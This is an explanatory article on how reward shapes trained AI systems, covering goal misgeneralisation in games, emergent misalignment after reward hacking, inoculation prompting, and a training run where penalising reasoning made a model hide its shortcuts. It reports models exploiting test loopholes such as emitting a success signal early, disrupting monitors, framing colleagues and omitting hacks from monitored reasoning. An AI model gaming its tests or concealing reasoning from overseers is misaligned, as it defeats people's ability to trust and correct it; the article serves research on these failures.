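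Training in hot rooms as well, with a correct reward, would teach three of the four policies to leave the heater off there. The fourth could not learn this because its only feature is the same in both kinds of room, so it acts the same way in both.

The designer still has reason to reward heating the cold room, since the room needs it. But a reward is unambiguously good only when all the behaviour it strengthens is behaviour the designer would want wherever it will occur. Whether a reward meets that condition depends on the learner as well as on the house and the people in it.

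### Reward as reinforcement and reward as a goal

In the learning rule, the reward r only scales a change to the weights. The formula doesn't require the trained policy to represent the reward, let alone pursue it. Since 2022, some AI safety researchers have argued on these grounds that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and that people are wrong to assume reward becomes the trained system's goal.

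A person might press a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens that processing. Later the robot may predict that the button causes the reward. By then its decisions favour tidy rooms, and if it pressed the button, the reward would train it to press buttons instead. On this view, a robot that can foresee this has a reason to leave the button alone.

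Training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward, regardless of whether they pursue the reward itself or something that always comes with it. If the target is the only red object in the training rooms, a policy that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people mostly pursue other things.

Critics reply that reward and task rarely match perfectly in training. Wherever the designer rewards the wrong thing, a system that does whatever it expects will be rewarded will outscore one that does the task. If the system can predict rewards well enough, training should therefore favour reward-seeking over time. This seems right, but it depends on the system trying such behaviour, since a robot that never touches the button in training earns nothing from touching it.

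The answer may also differ for systems that plan. Some predict where each plan would lead and choose the one whose result scores highest on an estimate of reward, which the system learns from experience. If its early rewards all came with finished tasks, the estimate may give high scores to finishing tasks, to receiving reward or to both, and it is hard to predict which. If it favours finishing tasks, the system may avoid rewards that would retrain it, much as a person may avoid an addictive drug. One critic therefore preferred the weaker claim that a trained system won't *necessarily* pursue reward.

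Language models are more likely than the robot to pursue reward because they have read about rewards and training before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore reason about reward early, and training can strengthen that reasoning. The researcher who made the original argument accepted this in 2025 and called the question empirical. The question is hard to settle even when we can read the model's reasoning. People who read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 often concluded at first that the model simply sought reward in each episode, but one contributor to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* thinks the correct reading is "we can't tell what it is".

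Reward may also shape a language model less than this debate suggests. A Google DeepMind team was surprised to find that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from its initial training on text and from learning by example, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team does not claim that this holds for other model families.

### The agent that ran past the coin

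Goal misgeneralisation is easier to study in games, where the reward is simple and known to be correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0.

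In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, just as the two thermostat rewards agree in a cold room.

The reward function ranks the behaviours correctly in the new levels, because getting the coin earns 10 and missing it earns 0, so by the test used earlier for faulty rewards, this is a failure to learn. But more training on the same levels would not help, because going right already gets the coin there. Langosco and colleagues expect learners to pick up substitute goals, such as going right, when these are simpler than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback.

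One definition of goal misgeneralisation distinguishes it from incompetence. It compares two explanations of the agent's path, either that the agent is pursuing some reward or that it is following a fixed rule with no goal. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the true reward is low but the goal-seeking explanation fits the path better. On a small grid, the method gave that explanation a probability of 0.9999 for an agent that walked to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that got stuck. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments.

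The CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting the coin, but the component that estimated value came to favour the end wall, while the component that chose actions learned to move right. The value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the agent walk through the end wall, the value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the agent kept going all 114 times it got there.

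Putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more variety reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, put the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level and found that the agent then handled coins placed anywhere in the level.

A little variety in training isn't always enough to make an agent generalise correctly. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept going to the corner when they moved the cheese. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner helped more as the region grew, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another remedy, in which an agent kept learning in the new levels without receiving rewards there, and reports that the agent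 generalised correctly.

In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things, which the reward did not specify.

Learners can also come to treat a means as an end even when the reward function is correct. In one game, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Marklund and colleagues, by contrast, traced a similar confusion to the reward function.

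Language models can similarly learn to respond to the style of a request instead of its harmfulness. In one experiment from IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models received harmful and harmless requests written in different styles. They learned to behave safely when a request looked like a test and unsafely when it looked like real use.

### Misbehaviour that spreads from rewarded hacks

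When a reward strengthens a bad habit in one kind of task, the habit may spread to other tasks. Researchers first saw a dramatic form of this in *fine-tuning*, which is further training on chosen examples. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also began to express anti-human views and misbehave in other ways unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

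In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its models learned through reinforcement learning to hack the rewards in coding tasks from its own production training, and then misbehaved in unrelated tests, including by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users. Outsiders could not tell how general the result was, because Anthropic's models and training environments are private.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute therefore repeated the study with public models in March 2026. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom used hard programming problems with three loopholes, such as ending the program with a success signal before the tests could fail. Some models learned about the loopholes from a prompt that included an instruction not to use them, and others from roughly 70,000 made-up articles, blog posts and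 papers. Some runs accidentally combined both methods.

The table shows how often some of the models that learned to hack then misbehaved. The overall rate is an average over six tests, and the table shows the two with the highest rates.

| Model | Source of the loopholes | Overall | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
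| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 7B | Both | 14.8% | 3% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Both | 2.3% | 14% | 0% |

Hacking was easy to reproduce, but the wider misbehaviour varied a lot between models and tests. The reward did not cause all of it, because reading the documents raised the misbehaviour rate in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. Olmo 7B had some of the highest rates, but a comparison model trained with the loopholes closed also drifted towards misbehaviour, so the effect of hacking on Olmo 7B is less certain. The increase for Olmo 32B was clearer.

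Golechha and colleagues suggest that three loopholes may be few enough for a model to memorise, and that a greater variety might teach it a general habit of exploiting tests and so cause more misbehaviour. A later experiment counts against this. Researchers trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a much more varied set of exploitable coding tasks without telling them about any loopholes. Both learned to hack, and also hacked more often in some new environments. But both scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted the monitor, as it had before training.

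The same experiment is some evidence against the models having a general drive for reward. A system with such a drive should look for an exploit wherever it can find out how it will be scored. These models often tried one trick and stopped, even when a short search would have found a better one. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a collection of tricks and a slight preference for using them. They could not rule out that longer or better training would have produced a more consistent reward seeker.

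Reward hacking carries over to new tasks more reliably than it leads to other kinds of misbehaviour. In another experiment, fine-tuning on hacks that did little harm raised the rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking did serious harm. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the result shows only that hacking carries over between similar tasks.

### Inoculation prompting

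If training will reinforce a bad behaviour anyway, designers may still be able to influence which tendency it strengthens. *Inoculation prompting* does this by asking for the behaviour during training and leaving out the request afterwards. The model learns from the same response, but that response now counts as following an instruction.

To test inoculation on two harmless habits, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model used both habits on other questions too. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, it still answered in Spanish, but in ordinary letters.

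They then used one prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", on three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacks, and odd tastes in art and music. In all three cases, the broad misbehaviour fell substantially, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour. With the insecure code, a similar prompt that mentioned no fault did not have this effect.

Tan and colleagues suggest that a prompt works by making the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model as a whole less. The thermostat's learning rule has the same property, because its factor of 1 − π is 0.5 for an action with a 50% chance but only 0.05 for one with a 95% chance. If a prompt already makes a hack very likely, training on the hack changes the weights very little.

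A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), supports part of this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned models on four kinds of flawed examples and found that prompts that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training usually suppressed it better afterwards. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, which used the model Qwen 2, none of the prompts brought out any hacking before training, yet they still reduced it afterwards, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

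Every example that the Qwen model learned from was a program that passed the visible test by hard-coding the answer. Even so, with two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. Wichers and colleagues think it learned from the examples to write valid code and follow instructions, without picking up the habit of hacking.

The method is sensitive to wording. In a test on flattery, a model trained only on examples where the user was right learned to agree with users who were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a related problem, that its prompts often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour at all, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings asked the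 model to play a villainous adviser.

Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misbehaviour in an inoculated model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts are more likely to do this if they put the model into an internal state similar to its state during training. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models, but it fits the idea that inoculation narrows the contexts in which a habit appears without removing the habit.

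Most of these tests used fine-tuning on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own behaviour, the results conflict. Anthropic reported that inoculation worked in its study. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts with Olmo 7B and got an unclear result. On two tests, the models that misbehaved most had been given inoculation prompts. The researchers later found that a setting they had used tends to reduce misbehaviour in general, which makes differences between prompts harder to see.

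The GPT-OSS and Kimi researchers tried the reverse, telling the models during training that hacking was unsafe and a sign of a misaligned model. If framing controls the spread, this warning should have increased it, because the models would be learning to do something they had just read was wrong. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered, but wider misbehaviour barely changed in the tests. The researchers found that the models never mentioned the warning in their transcripts, so it may have had little influence on what they learned.

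### Google's misplaced penalty

Penalties can also strengthen or weaken the wrong tendency. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which Google accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details.

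Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features that suggest hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning might therefore have thought the penalty was working.

If the 26% figure reflects an equal increase in the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start:

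| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

By this rough calculation, hacks that the model didn't mention became about four times as common, while those it did mention fell by only a tenth. Hacking-related words fell much more, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned.

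The run was small and was not part of training any released model. But Google also had a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and there the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This makes it likely that the pressure on the reasoning, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused the fall in mentions.

A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by giving up the shortcut or by leaving out the words that reveal it. It may lose the reward for passing the task if it gives up the shortcut, but not if it only leaves out the words. Google meant the penalty to discourage shortcuts, but it mainly discouraged the model from writing about them. Dragan and Popa give this training run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.
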